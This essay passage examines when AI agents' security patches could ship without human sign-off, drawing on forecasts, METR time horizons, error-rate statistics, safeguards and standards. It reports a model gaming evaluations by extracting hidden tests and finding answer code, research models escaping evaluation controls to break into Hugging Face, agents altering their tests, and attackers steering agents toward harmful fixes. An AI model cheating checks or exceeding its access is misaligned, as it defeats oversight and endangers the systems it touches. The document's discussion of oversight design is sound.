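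In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores expert predictions, found that its median expert had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. If the security experts in the October 2025 survey made the same error, their dates for AI capabilities are too late. The size of any correction is uncertain because the institute asked different people about different tasks. Correcting the dates would also assume that better benchmark scores mean better security patches.

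Events since the Aitel and Geer article support the same conclusion. About 15 months after the two described judging exploitability as work for people, Aitel's employer reported that its agents were confirming flaws with very few false positives. Agents had taken over much of the work, but Aitel and Geer's claim may still be partly right, because triggering a flaw in a test environment is easier than deciding whether an attacker could reach it inside a particular company.

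Experts can also expect too much. According to 1Password's revised account, its team expected many more AI-written patches to succeed than actually did, perhaps because the team had chosen hard vulnerabilities. AI can therefore improve on benchmarks faster than experts expect and still do worse than they expect on a difficult new vulnerability.

Lbath and colleagues collected 503 statements about AI and security from AI developers, vendors, maintainers, government agencies and researchers. They identified seven consequences that people commonly expected and compared these with public records. Disclosures rose sharply in 2026, and people reported several times as many severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more, but the time it took to fix bugs and the time it took to attack them had hardly changed. So far, predictions about what AI would find have been more accurate than predictions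 about how quickly people would act on it.

### Why adoption need not follow capability

Underestimating what AI can do need not mean underestimating how soon organisations will rely on it. Suppose an expert thinks an organisation will drop approval only after three things have happened, and gives a date for each (the years are invented):

| Condition | Original forecast | If agents improve two years sooner |
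|---|---|---|
| Agents write good enough patches | 2029 | 2027 |
| The organisation can show that they are good enough | 2030 | 2030 |
| Someone accepts responsibility for unread patches | 2032 | 2032 |
| **Approval ends** | **2032** | **2032** |

Human sign-off can be removed only when the last condition is met, so an expert can be wrong by two years about capability and still be right about when sign-off will end. If patch quality were the only condition, the same error would move the forecast from 2029 to 2027.

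The conditions affect each other. Better agents may be better at testing patches, which would bring the second date forward. Better agents also find more flaws, and a company that can't review all the fixes may drop approval before anyone has shown that doing so is safe, which is the second condition. The expert's forecast would then be too late, for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the patches.

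Project Glasswing gave a few large US technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which lets researchers see how adoption responded to a sudden gain in capability. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies that had no access. Relative to that group, the companies with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures and increased their disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities by about 150%. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

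That is a good result for the companies, because they handled many more flaws without falling behind. But the large gain in finding flaws did not shorten the time needed to fix each one. The companies may have kept the same reviews and assigned more people to them, or spent less time on each patch. Release schedules could also have kept the overall time steady even if approvals became faster. Mosk's comparison group may differ in other ways, since companies in different countries can have different reasons to disclose a flaw.

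Outside researchers, who sell their findings through bug bounties, reported about half as many vulnerabilities in the code of companies with access to the strongest models and more in other companies' code, because they had adapted to the new tools by looking for flaws elsewhere. A company without access could therefore face more reports without the same help in handling them, and its date for dropping human approval could differ from a Glasswing member's even if both relied on the same forecast of AI progress.

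## What measured progress implies about the date

Another way to estimate a date is to measure how fast agents have improved and extend the trend. Lbath and colleagues worked out when agents first managed each part of vulnerability research on real software, including writing and checking patches. Their dates show how far agents had got by November 2026. METR, which ran the experiment with maintainers described earlier, tracks the length of tasks agents can complete, and that trend gives a rate of progress to extrapolate.

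### A scale for autonomy and correctness

Lbath and colleagues define each level of autonomy by the work left to a person. The examples apply these levels to the flawed image library.

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | An engineer writes the patch alone |
| A1 | Advise a person who does all the work | It suggests where a length check is missing |
| A2 | Carry out exact steps that a person sets | It adds a check to the function the engineer names |
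| A3 | Plan and run the task, with a person preparing the target or helping when it gets stuck | It writes and tests a patch after an engineer gets the library to build |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without help | It turns the bug report into a tested patch |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work on many of them over long periods | It picks the library itself, fixes it and moves on to another |

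A separate scale, from C0 to C3, rates how often the agent's results are right. At C0, most are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1 ("capable"), most are right, but each is still worth checking. At C2 ("expert"), they are right about as often as an expert's. C3 requires expert accuracy on code that specialists and fuzzers have examined for years.

Checking the finished patch doesn't lower the autonomy level, so an agent can reach A4 while a maintainer still reads and approves every line.

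AI agents did much of the scoring. They searched more than 50,000 sources, read in full the 1,100 most likely to affect the results, and scored each combination of task and access level twice. One agent then argued for higher levels and another for lower ones. When two of the researchers scored the 16 most recent combinations themselves, they agreed with the system on only 10. They wrote down their scoring preferences, had the system score everything again, and then agreed with it on 15. The improvement shows that the system could follow their preferences, but another team might have had different ones. For 25 entries with no published accuracy rate, the researchers chose the correctness category themselves, using evidence such as merged fixes and benchmark results.

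### The dates for patching

The table gives the first dates for writing patches and for checking them.

| What agents did | Writing patches | Checking patches |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps, "capable" | January 2024 | January 2024 |
| Unaided work, "capable" | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Unaided work, "capable", in a system anyone can sign up for | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Unaided work, "expert", in a system for selected partners | September 2026 | September 2026 |

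Agents took two months to go from "capable" to "expert" at finding flaws, and 11 months at patching them. Lbath and colleagues think the date for expert patching is probably later because people rarely report what share of patches were correct. Agents may therefore have reached expert accuracy before that date.

They also may not have reached it yet. Both September 2026 dates rest on one source, OpenAI's account of its Defense Factory, where human reviewers also helped keep the rollback rate at 0.53%. The October 2025 date for writing patches has broader support, including CodeMender's accepted fixes, a fix that an agent from the company depthfirst wrote for the networking software Netty, and PortGPT's kernel backports. But Google's researchers reviewed CodeMender's patches before maintainers saw them, so the acceptances partly reflect the researchers' work.

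Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence as a developer's own claim, a report with details that others can check, or a result confirmed by an independent party. When they dropped the developers' unsupported claims, the date for writing patches without help didn't change, but the date for checking them without help moved from October 2025 to September 2026, and publicly available systems no longer qualified.

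OpenAI's account passes this stricter test because it includes checkable details. Anyone who doubts that a rollback rate measures correctness would have to exclude it too. Doing so would leave no well-supported case of an agent checking patches unaided, which is the work an agent would have to take over from the human reviewer. Lbath and colleagues call remediation, which covers both writing and checking patches, the least measured part of their map. Independent parties have confirmed the highest levels for finding flaws in lab, partner and public systems, but not the highest levels for patching.

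Even if an agent were firmly rated "expert", at nine correct results in ten, a project that merged 100 of its patches unread would ship about ten wrong ones. The scale has no higher category for an agent that is right 99 times in 100.

### Extrapolating from METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% horizon is shorter because the agent has to succeed more often.

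METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A project is unlikely to merge patches unread from an agent that fails one time in five. This section assumes that a project would want 99% reliability on patches that would take a skilled engineer four hours. The calculation that follows is not METR's.

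The simplest model gives the agent the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work. A 50% chance of getting through 16 hours then means a failure rate of about 4% an hour, and shorter tasks succeed more often because they leave less time for a mistake. The horizon at 99% is:

> 99% horizon = 50% horizon × ln(0.99) / ln(0.50)
>
> = 960 minutes × 0.0145
>
> ≈ 14 minutes

Starting from the 80% horizon, the same formula with ln(0.80) gives 186 minutes × 0.045, or about 8 minutes. To get from there to four hours, the horizon has to double between four and five times:

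> doublings needed = log₂(240 / 14) ≈ 4.1, or log₂(240 / 8.4) ≈ 4.8

The horizon has been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. At that rate, the agents would reach four hours at 99% reliability roughly 16 to 19 months after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is between August and November 2027.

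The date depends heavily on the target. It would be eight months earlier if the project only needed patches that take an hour, and about 13 months later if it required 99.9% reliability instead of 99%.

The date depends as much on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would bring the date forward to between April and June 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a slower rate of a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025. If each doubling takes seven months, models would not reach 99% reliability on four-hour patches until late 2028 or early 2029.

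Extrapolation can also underestimate progress, as a forecast by METR's Ajeya Cotra shows. In January 2026 she expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

### Newer measurements

METR has since found it harder to update the series. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model cheaply and a test of conceptual reasoning. Scores on such tasks don't translate directly into a time horizon. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

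METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. This weakness is a concern for patching, because a reviewer has to judge what a program's owners want as well as check whether its tests pass.

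Progress might also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by well-specified tests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR credited most of the speedup to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

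Simply halving the four-month doubling time because of that report would be a mistake. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, so recent horizons may already include it. The extra speed may also be temporary, since economists have attributed much of it to higher spending.

### How uncertain the starting point is

METR's longest horizons are rough estimates. Cotra notes that the test set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long they take people. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The same formula converts the ends of that interval to 99% horizons of about 5 minutes and 57 minutes. Reaching a 99% horizon of four hours would take eight months from the upper end and 23 months from the lower end.

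The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful, given METR's own figures for Mythos Preview. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant rate would mean an 80% horizon of more than five hours, but METR measured just over three. The agent evidently fails on short tasks more often than a constant rate would imply.

OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, and the agents would have completed about 21% of the longer tasks. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than a constant failure rate would predict, and making tasks shorter improves reliability by less.

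METR instead fits a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve, to the logarithm of task length, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A curve of this type through both Mythos Preview horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, half the lower of the two earlier estimates. That moves the date to March 2028. The 4-minute figure is a guess, because two horizons barely constrain the curve near 99%. To measure 99% reliability directly, METR would need hundreds of attempts at short tasks and almost no grading errors.

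Evidence from everyday work moves the date much further. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares benchmarks with company data. In the company data, agents achieved 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The table uses a four-month doubling time throughout and counts from October 2026 for the company data.

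| Starting point | Failure model | 99% horizon | Four hours at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 50% horizon | Constant rate | 14 minutes | August 2027 |
| Mythos Preview, 80% horizon | Constant rate | 8 minutes | November 2027 |
| Mythos Preview, both horizons | Logistic curve | 4 minutes | March 2028 |
| Work at OpenAI, 80% success | Constant rate | 43 seconds | Mid-2029 |
| Work at Google, 80% success | Constant rate | 24 seconds | Late 2029 |

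The company figures and METR's measure human time differently, so the gap between them doesn't prove that METR's are wrong. METR times skilled programmers who are often new to the code, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, so a four-hour METR task might take a project's own maintainer less than half an hour. But Naam finds that this difference can't explain the whole gap. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. If he is right, the last two dates are too early.

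Performance at lower reliability levels has improved faster. From March to October, OpenAI's agents raised their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks from 23% to 46%. That improvement is a great help to someone who checks the results, but it may not bring the agents any closer to the 99% reliability that would let that person stop checking.

### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are not security patches. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that they are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas real tasks often depend on other work and on goals that change. The time a patch takes is also a poor guide to its difficulty. A seven-line fix might take an afternoon because someone has to find every other route to the same flaw, but an agent could write the seven lines in a minute without looking for those routes.

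A result can pass an automatic grader and still be wrong. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that set out the expected answer. An agent that cheated in these ways on a security patch could earn a perfect score and leave the flaw open.

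Even if agents don't cheat, the grader limits what the time horizon can show. Suppose an agent's patches pass the tests 99% of the time, but one in ten of the passing patches is wrong. Only about 89% of its attempts produce a correct patch, and a longer time horizon wouldn't raise that share unless the tests also improved.

In another respect, 99% is too strict. METR counts a task as failed if the agent gives up, but an agent that gives up on a patch does little harm, because a person can take over. Suppose an agent delivers patches for 60 of 100 flaws, and 59 of those patches are correct. Its success rate is 59%, yet fewer than 2% of the patches it delivers are wrong. The correctness scale measures the share of delivered results that are right, so it is a better guide than the time horizon for deciding whether to merge patches unread. However, few developers publish that share for patches.

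### Ability, proof and adoption

Three dates are easy to confuse: when agents become good enough, when somebody can show that they are, and when organisations stop requiring approval.

When agents will be capable enough depends on the kind of patch. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Their success at patching probably varies as much. An agent could be ready to copy accepted fixes into older versions years before it is ready to repair a login system, so a single date for all patching would be too late for the first job and too early for the second.

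According to Lbath and colleagues' map, developers claimed by October 2025 that their agents were checking patches unaided, but evidence with checkable details arrived 11 months later. Some of this delay is unavoidable. In Li and Paxson's study of ordinary fixes, developers typically took half a year to finish an incomplete fix, so a project that merged agents' patches in September 2026 wouldn't know until at least spring 2027 how many had left the flaw open.

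Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a project that waits for six months of results could be judging a model two releases old. It could then keep using the tested model and miss the improvements, or assume that the new one is at least as reliable on every kind of bug. Adding the six months to the dates in the table moves the earliest from August 2027 to February 2028 and the latest to about spring 2030.

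Adoption also depends on who can use the best systems. A public system reached expert accuracy at finding flaws about nine months after the first system of any kind did. If the same delay applied to patching, counting from September 2026, a public system would reach that level around June 2027. This extrapolates from one case, and Lbath and colleagues put the delay at between a few days and almost ten months. Organisations that can only use models they run themselves may wait longer. By November 2026, nobody had shown a freely downloadable model patching real software unaided, although benchmark results suggest some could.

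An organisation can have access to a good agent without having control over it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published up to March 2026 and found that researchers had built agents able to act, but had not yet set clear limits on the agents' authority or made their behaviour auditable by others. A bank might need both before it let an agent merge a fix to its payment system, however high the agent's scores, while a company with a long backlog might not wait for either.

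## The evidence and conditions that would justify removing sign-off

An organisation could settle the argument over human sign-off for its own patches by deciding in advance which results would end the requirement and which would bring it back. It would have to collect most of the evidence itself. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. They rated the evidence for automatic patch validation, which consists of one benchmark and one vendor's figure, as "weak". They also list automated checks with known error rates as an open problem.

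### A study that agents could fail

The study can run while people still approve every patch. The automated system records which patches it would have shipped without human review, and researchers draw a random sample from those. A company that picked the sample by hand could fill it with easy fixes, even without meaning to. Researchers leave out patches that the checks rejected, since a person would still review those after sign-off is removed.

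Security experts then try to break each patch without knowing who wrote it or what the automated checks concluded. The sample should include human-written patches for similar flaws, because experts looking hard for faults will find some in anybody's work. In METR's experiment, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had previously merged. A finding that 8% of an agent's patches were wrong would be alarming if the figure for human patches were 2%, but reassuring if it were 12%.

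Researchers have to define a "wrong" patch before they start. A reasonable definition covers patches that leave an attack path open, add a new flaw or break behaviour the owners intended. Researchers should count complaints about style separately, since METR's maintainers often refused changes over style alone.

Experts also miss flaws, so the researchers should include some patches they already know to be wrong and measure how many the experts catch. The researchers should follow the whole sample for at least a year, because a six-month follow-up would have missed about half of the incomplete fixes in Li and Paxson's study. A reward for anyone who finds a way around a patch would help uncover flaws sooner, provided it applies equally to human and AI patches.

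Finally, the study should report results by type of flaw. Suppose an agent writes 3,000 patches without a mistake, but 2,900 fix memory-safety bugs and 100 fix login code. The evidence about login code then comes from only 100 patches. The study should also record what information the agent received, because 1Password's agents did much worse when their guidance was wrong.

### How many patches are enough

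A run of correct patches limits how high the true error rate can plausibly be. If a share *p* of an agent's patches is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen patches are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

300 correct patches in a row support a claim that fewer than 1% of patches are wrong, and 3,000 support a claim that fewer than 0.1% are. If the sample contains mistakes, the organisation needs more patches to support the same claim.

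| Wrong patches found | Sample needed to support 1% | Sample needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Five failures in 1,000 fall just short of supporting a claim that the true failure rate is at most 1%, even though the observed rate is 0.5%. The usual two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%.

Insisting on no failures would reject many good agents. An agent that gets one patch in 1,000 wrong has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a mistake, and one that gets one in 10,000 wrong has a 74% chance. The organisation may prefer a larger sample with a few permitted failures, but it must set the sample size and the number of permitted failures beforehand. If it keeps adding patches until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

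The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every wrong patch. If they catch only 80% of wrong patches, then 300 apparently correct patches support an upper bound of 1.25% on the share that are wrong, and the organisation needs 375 to support a bound of 1%.

Each patch should also be independent evidence, but often it isn't. Suppose an agent writes ten patches for each of 30 flaws. All ten patches for a flaw may be right or wrong together, depending on whether the agent understood it. In the worst case, the 300 patches are worth no more than 30 and support only the claim that the error rate is below about 10%. 1Password's thousands of patches for six vulnerabilities have the same limitation.

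Comparing an agent's patches with people's can take hundreds or thousands of patches. Suppose 7% of human-written fixes are wrong, which is Li and Paxson's estimate of the share that are incomplete, and the agent has the same error rate. To have an 80% chance of showing that the agent's rate is no more than two percentage points higher, researchers need about 2,000 patches from each group. If they would accept a difference of five points, they need about 320 from each.

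If two experts each spent half an hour on each of 3,000 patches, they would need 3,000 hours in total, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Google or OpenAI could easily afford that, but a volunteer project could not and would have to rely on somebody else's results.

The error rate an organisation should accept depends on the system being patched, so statistics alone can't settle it. If agents ship 1,000 patches a month, a 1% error rate means ten wrong patches and a 0.1% rate means one. Ten may be tolerable in an internal reporting tool, but even one could be too many in a system that moves money.

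### When the record no longer applies

A track record describes a particular agent working on a particular kind of code, so changing either can make the record worthless. Suppose an organisation collects 100 suitable patches a month and changes model every two and a half months. It will have only 250 patches from each model and never reach 300. It can keep each model for longer, or start again after each change with people reviewing every patch. Testing the new model on the old flaws is a useful first check, but the published fixes may now be in its training data.

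OpenAI found that its agents rated severity differently depending on their instructions, so it began to keep numbered versions of its prompts and test them repeatedly. An organisation that relies on an agent's track record would have to treat a new prompt or tool as a change to the agent and repeat at least some of the tests.

The automated checks may also perform differently in a new codebase. An agent with 3,000 correct patches to a well-tested C library may owe much of that record to the tests, which stopped its bad patches before anyone counted them. If the organisation moves the agent to a program with few tests, more mistakes will ship even though the agent hasn't changed.

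Attackers pose a different problem because they don't choose their targets at random. Somebody who learns which checks a project uses can look for mistakes those checks miss, or write a bug report that leads the agent to a harmful fix. PCI SSC, the council that sets security standards for card payments, advises organisations in its *AI Principles* to treat an AI system as a potential "malicious insider" when they plan for attacks. None of the evidence Lbath and colleagues graded came from testing a defence against attackers who used language models. A study should therefore also give skilled attackers full knowledge of the checks and let them try to get a bad patch through. Their successes would show where the measured error rate can't be trusted, although they wouldn't yield an error rate themselves.

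### Conditions for shipping unread patches

Even with a good record, some patches will be wrong, so the organisation also needs ways to limit the harm they cause. Brockman writes that OpenAI is designing systems in which a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. The table applies the same idea to patches that nobody reads.

| Condition | Failure it limits | What it can miss |
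|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Mistakes the agent can't recognise in its own work | Mistakes that the agent and the check share |
| Staged rollout | A patch that breaks every machine at once, as CrowdStrike's update did | An incomplete fix that breaks nothing |
| Tested rollback | A long outage after a bad patch | Harm done before anyone notices |
| Narrow permissions | Damage outside the code the agent is fixing | Damage inside that code |
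| Logs | Failures that nobody can trace or explain | Everything, unless somebody acts on them |
| Random audits | A decline in quality that causes no visible trouble | Most individual wrong patches |
| Trigger that restores review | Continued shipping after the agent gets worse | Patches that shipped before the trigger |

An independent check should be substantially different from the agent that wrote the patch. Cloudflare recommends using one model to find flaws and an entirely different one to confirm them, and the same advice makes sense for patches. Still, Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three versions of a program, all written by language models, provided only 43% of the benefit that fully independent versions would have. A fuzzer or a proof should therefore add more than a third model would.

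The system must also count a check that couldn't run as a failed check. When OpenAI tried to reproduce suspected flaws, missing dependencies made it hard to tell whether a flaw was absent or the test hadn't worked. If no human reads the patch, the same confusion could lead the system to approve it when the test environment was broken.

The 3/*n* rule also helps determine how large the first stage of a rollout should be. If a patch runs on 300 machines without a crash, the organisation can be fairly confident that it crashes fewer than 1% of similar machines. But a fault that crashes one machine in 1,000 has about a 74% chance of going unnoticed at that stage, and it would crash about 1,000 machines in a fleet of a million. The early machines should also vary in age and configuration, because testing on 300 identical laptops provides little more evidence than testing on one.

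A patching agent should be able to change only the code it is working on, with credentials that expire and give access to nothing else, because an agent can do harm without shipping a patch. OpenAI says that in July 2026 its research models escaped the controls on an evaluation and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face, using exposed credentials and chains of vulnerabilities to reach connected systems.

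PCI SSC advises that logs record the agent's inputs and, where possible, the reasoning behind its output. In TechRadar, Mondoo's co-founder also asks for a time-stamped list of the commands an agent ran and the state of the system before and after. He wants the agent to write a plan before it acts, listing the affected systems, the evidence that the flaw is exploitable on them and the steps for undoing the change. An organisation could require such a plan even when no one has to approve it, because an engineer called in after a patch fails will need those steps.

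### Audits and the trigger

Random audits have to be large enough to detect a decline in patch quality. Suppose agents ship 1,000 patches a month and a person reads 50 chosen at random. The organisation could bring back full review after finding one wrong patch in a month's audit, or wait until it finds two. The table gives the chance of each happening in a given month, assuming the auditor recognises every wrong patch.

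| True share of wrong patches | One wrong patch restores review | Two wrong patches restore review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 3% |
| 2% | 64% | 26% |
| 5% | 92% | 72% |

If 0.5% of patches are wrong and the organisation accepts that rate, the stricter trigger will needlessly restore review about once every five months. The looser trigger will rarely do so, but if the error rate rises to 2%, it has only about a one in four chance of restoring review each month. Reading 200 patches a month instead of 50 would help more than choosing a different trigger.

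Review should also resume, without waiting for an audit, if someone bypasses an unread patch, an agent tries to alter its tests, or the model changes. People should then also read the unread patches shipped since the last good audit, starting with those on systems that outsiders can reach.

A trigger for restoring sign-off is useful only if somebody can still review the patches. After a year without sign-off, the reviewers may have moved to other jobs or forgotten the code. The organisation therefore has to keep paying reviewers it may seldom need, which reduces the savings from removing sign-off. Audits can keep some of the reviewers' skills current.

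The system should automatically stop merging patches that no human has read when the trigger condition occurs. Someone outside the team should have to approve restarting these merges.

### A dependency version bump

Three invented patches show how the standard would apply. In the first, an online shop uses version 2.1 of the image library from the earlier example, and the library's maintainers release version 2.1.1 with the correct length check and no other changes. A bot proposes a one-line change to the shop's list of dependencies.

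The shop can collect evidence quickly. A company with a few hundred code repositories may see 300 such updates within weeks, and it can also check how the same update fared in other projects' tests. Most of the failures it finds will be visible, such as a program that no longer builds. If the update causes trouble, the shop can return to version 2.1 by changing the same line back, although this also restores the flaw. Lbath and colleagues already advise operators to merge automatic dependency updates after tests.

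The release itself could still be dangerous, because an attacker may have taken over the maintainer's account, or an agent may have written the fix and merged it without anyone reading it. The shop can limit the rule to small releases from publishers it already uses, verify the signature and check whether the library's maintainers still review their fixes. Under those conditions, this case meets the standard now, because people upstream have read the change even if the shop gives up its own approval.

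### A bounds check in a parser

In the second case, an agent itself writes the length check for the image library, and nobody else has reviewed it. Automated checks, especially fuzzing and proofs, work unusually well for this kind of flaw.

The published results are still far from the standard. In the study by Wang and colleagues, reviewers judged 22% of the Codex patches that survived fuzzing to be symptom fixes. To reduce that share to 1%, another check would have to catch at least 96% of the symptom fixes, and more if it also rejected correct patches. A proof might catch that many if it covers the metadata as well as the header.

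The project also has to write down what should happen to long labels, because a patch that rejected the whole image could still be proved memory-safe.

A small library that fixes five such flaws a year would need 60 years to collect 300 patches. Its maintainers would have to rely on a record from similar projects and confirm that their own tests and fuzz harnesses are as good as those projects'. Google is well placed to build that record, because its engineers and the maintainers still read the patches it attaches to OSS-Fuzz reports. If Google published how many they rejected and tracked the rest for a year, some well-tested libraries might have the evidence they now lack to drop sign-off for simple bounds checks.

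### Login logic in a hospital or factory

The third patch is for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to hospital patients. Every unit accepts the same maintenance password, and an attacker who learns it could change a dose. An agent's patch disables the maintenance account, which blocks the attack, and all the tests pass. But nurses on some wards use that account to restart a pump when the hospital network is down, which the manual doesn't mention. In a factory, a similar patch could stop an operator from logging in to shut down a machine.

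The manufacturer may have only ten comparable patches in its history. Even if all ten were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 26%. Records from web applications would help little, because people use those logins in different circumstances.

The usual safeguards are weaker here as well. A staged rollout protects most patients, but the first few still bear the risk. Rolling back the patch may require somebody to visit each pump. Disconnecting a device during an attack could stop its alarms from reaching the nurses' station. PCI SSC acknowledges that organisations may trust an AI system to isolate machines during an attack without prior approval, but warns that attackers could misuse this to take services down. A hospital would have to decide beforehand which devices an agent must never disconnect.

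Someone who knows the code and someone who knows how the ward or factory works should both still sign off on this patch. An agent can still draft it and build the tests. The manufacturer could reconsider requiring sign-off if it had a complete written account of who must be able to log in, including during emergencies, and could test patches against that account in a realistic simulation. Additional correct patches to other software wouldn't be enough to justify removing sign-off here.

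### What the standards require

A company that is satisfied with its evidence may still have to keep some form of approval. Businesses that handle payment cards must follow PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Version 4.0.1 was still current in mid-2026, when PCI SSC invited comments on it until 20 July, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

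PCI DSS requires a security review of custom software before release, but the review may be manual, automated or both. If people do the review, the reviewer can't be the author, and a manager has to approve the result. Those two conditions don't apply to a fully automated review, so PCI DSS doesn't require a person to read every patch.

Another part of the standard, which is harder to automate, requires every change to a live system to have "documented change approval by authorized parties", testing, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails. Rolling back a security patch restores the vulnerability, so the company may also need to switch off the vulnerable feature. Assessors pick recent changes and trace each one to its records.

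PCI DSS doesn't settle whether one approval can cover many patches. The *AI Principles*, published in 2025 according to PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), give some guidance but set no requirements. They advise against letting AI give management-level approval or run the whole process from writing code to deploying it without a person involved. But they allow a responsible person to authorise an AI system to patch networked machines, with anything from a blanket approval to a separate one for each machine, depending on the risk.

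A retailer could reasonably read this as allowing a standing approval to install vendors' patches. It is much less clear that the same approval could cover code written by the retailer's own agent, because an agent that writes, tests and ships a fix is close to the full automation the guidance advises against. The retailer would at least have to link each patch to the standing approval, so that an assessor could see who authorised it and under what limits.

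SLSA is a voluntary framework for securing the way software is produced. Level 4, the highest level of its *Source* requirements, requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change on a protected branch. One other person must review a patch submitted by a person, but two people must review a patch that an agent submits under its own account. Even a backport generally needs a fresh review, since approval in one branch doesn't carry over to another.

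SLSA lets an organisation allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes without the two approvals. Its example is Dependabot, so the version bump fits easily. The exception doesn't rule out a patching agent, but it requires that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A project using it for an agent should protect the agent's prompts in the same way, because an engineer who can rewrite them unnoticed can change what the agent merges. A project could also drop to Level 3, which requires it to enforce and document its own technical controls but not to have two people review each change. Its users could then see that it had made a different choice.

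The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts more emphasis on speed. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers of most products that contain software to deal with vulnerabilities without delay, including by providing security updates. They must separate those updates from new features where technically feasible. Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically by default and let users opt out. The Act's preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. Manufacturers must also test and review the security of their products regularly, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve each patch.

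Most of these duties apply from December 2027. The Act excludes medical devices covered by the EU's separate device rules, so the infusion pump's manufacturer would have to consult those rules instead.

### Who answers for an unread patch

PCI SSC advises that one named individual should be responsible for what an AI system does, because the system can't accept responsibility itself. With a standing approval, that would be the person who authorised the whole class of patches. They would answer for the evidence, the limits on the agent and the trigger, rather than for code they had never seen. This could be more honest than having a maintainer sign off on 80 patches after skimming them in an afternoon. It would also place a lot of responsibility on one person, who should have the power to stop the agent.

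Customers who suffer harm will usually seek compensation from the company that supplied the software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can owe compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed data even if the victim can't prove the manufacturer was careless. Letting an agent write the patch would not excuse the manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover open-source software that volunteers supply outside a business, but a company that builds the image library into its photo app may be liable for harm caused by the library's bad patch.

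The directive protects individuals rather than businesses. If a patch that no one has read takes a supermarket's tills offline for a day, the supermarket's claim for lost sales will depend largely on its contract with the supplier, and software contracts often limit such claims.

Where a claim does depend on carelessness, either side could use the study and the logs. A supplier that measured its agent's errors, kept within its limits and restored review on time could use them as evidence that it acted reasonably. If a supplier's managers had switched off the trigger to clear a backlog, the claimant could use the record of that as evidence of carelessness.

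AI developers could take on some of the risk by contract. If a developer offered to pay for damage from failed bounds checks but not from failed login patches, customers would learn more about what it trusts its agent to do than they would from a benchmark score.
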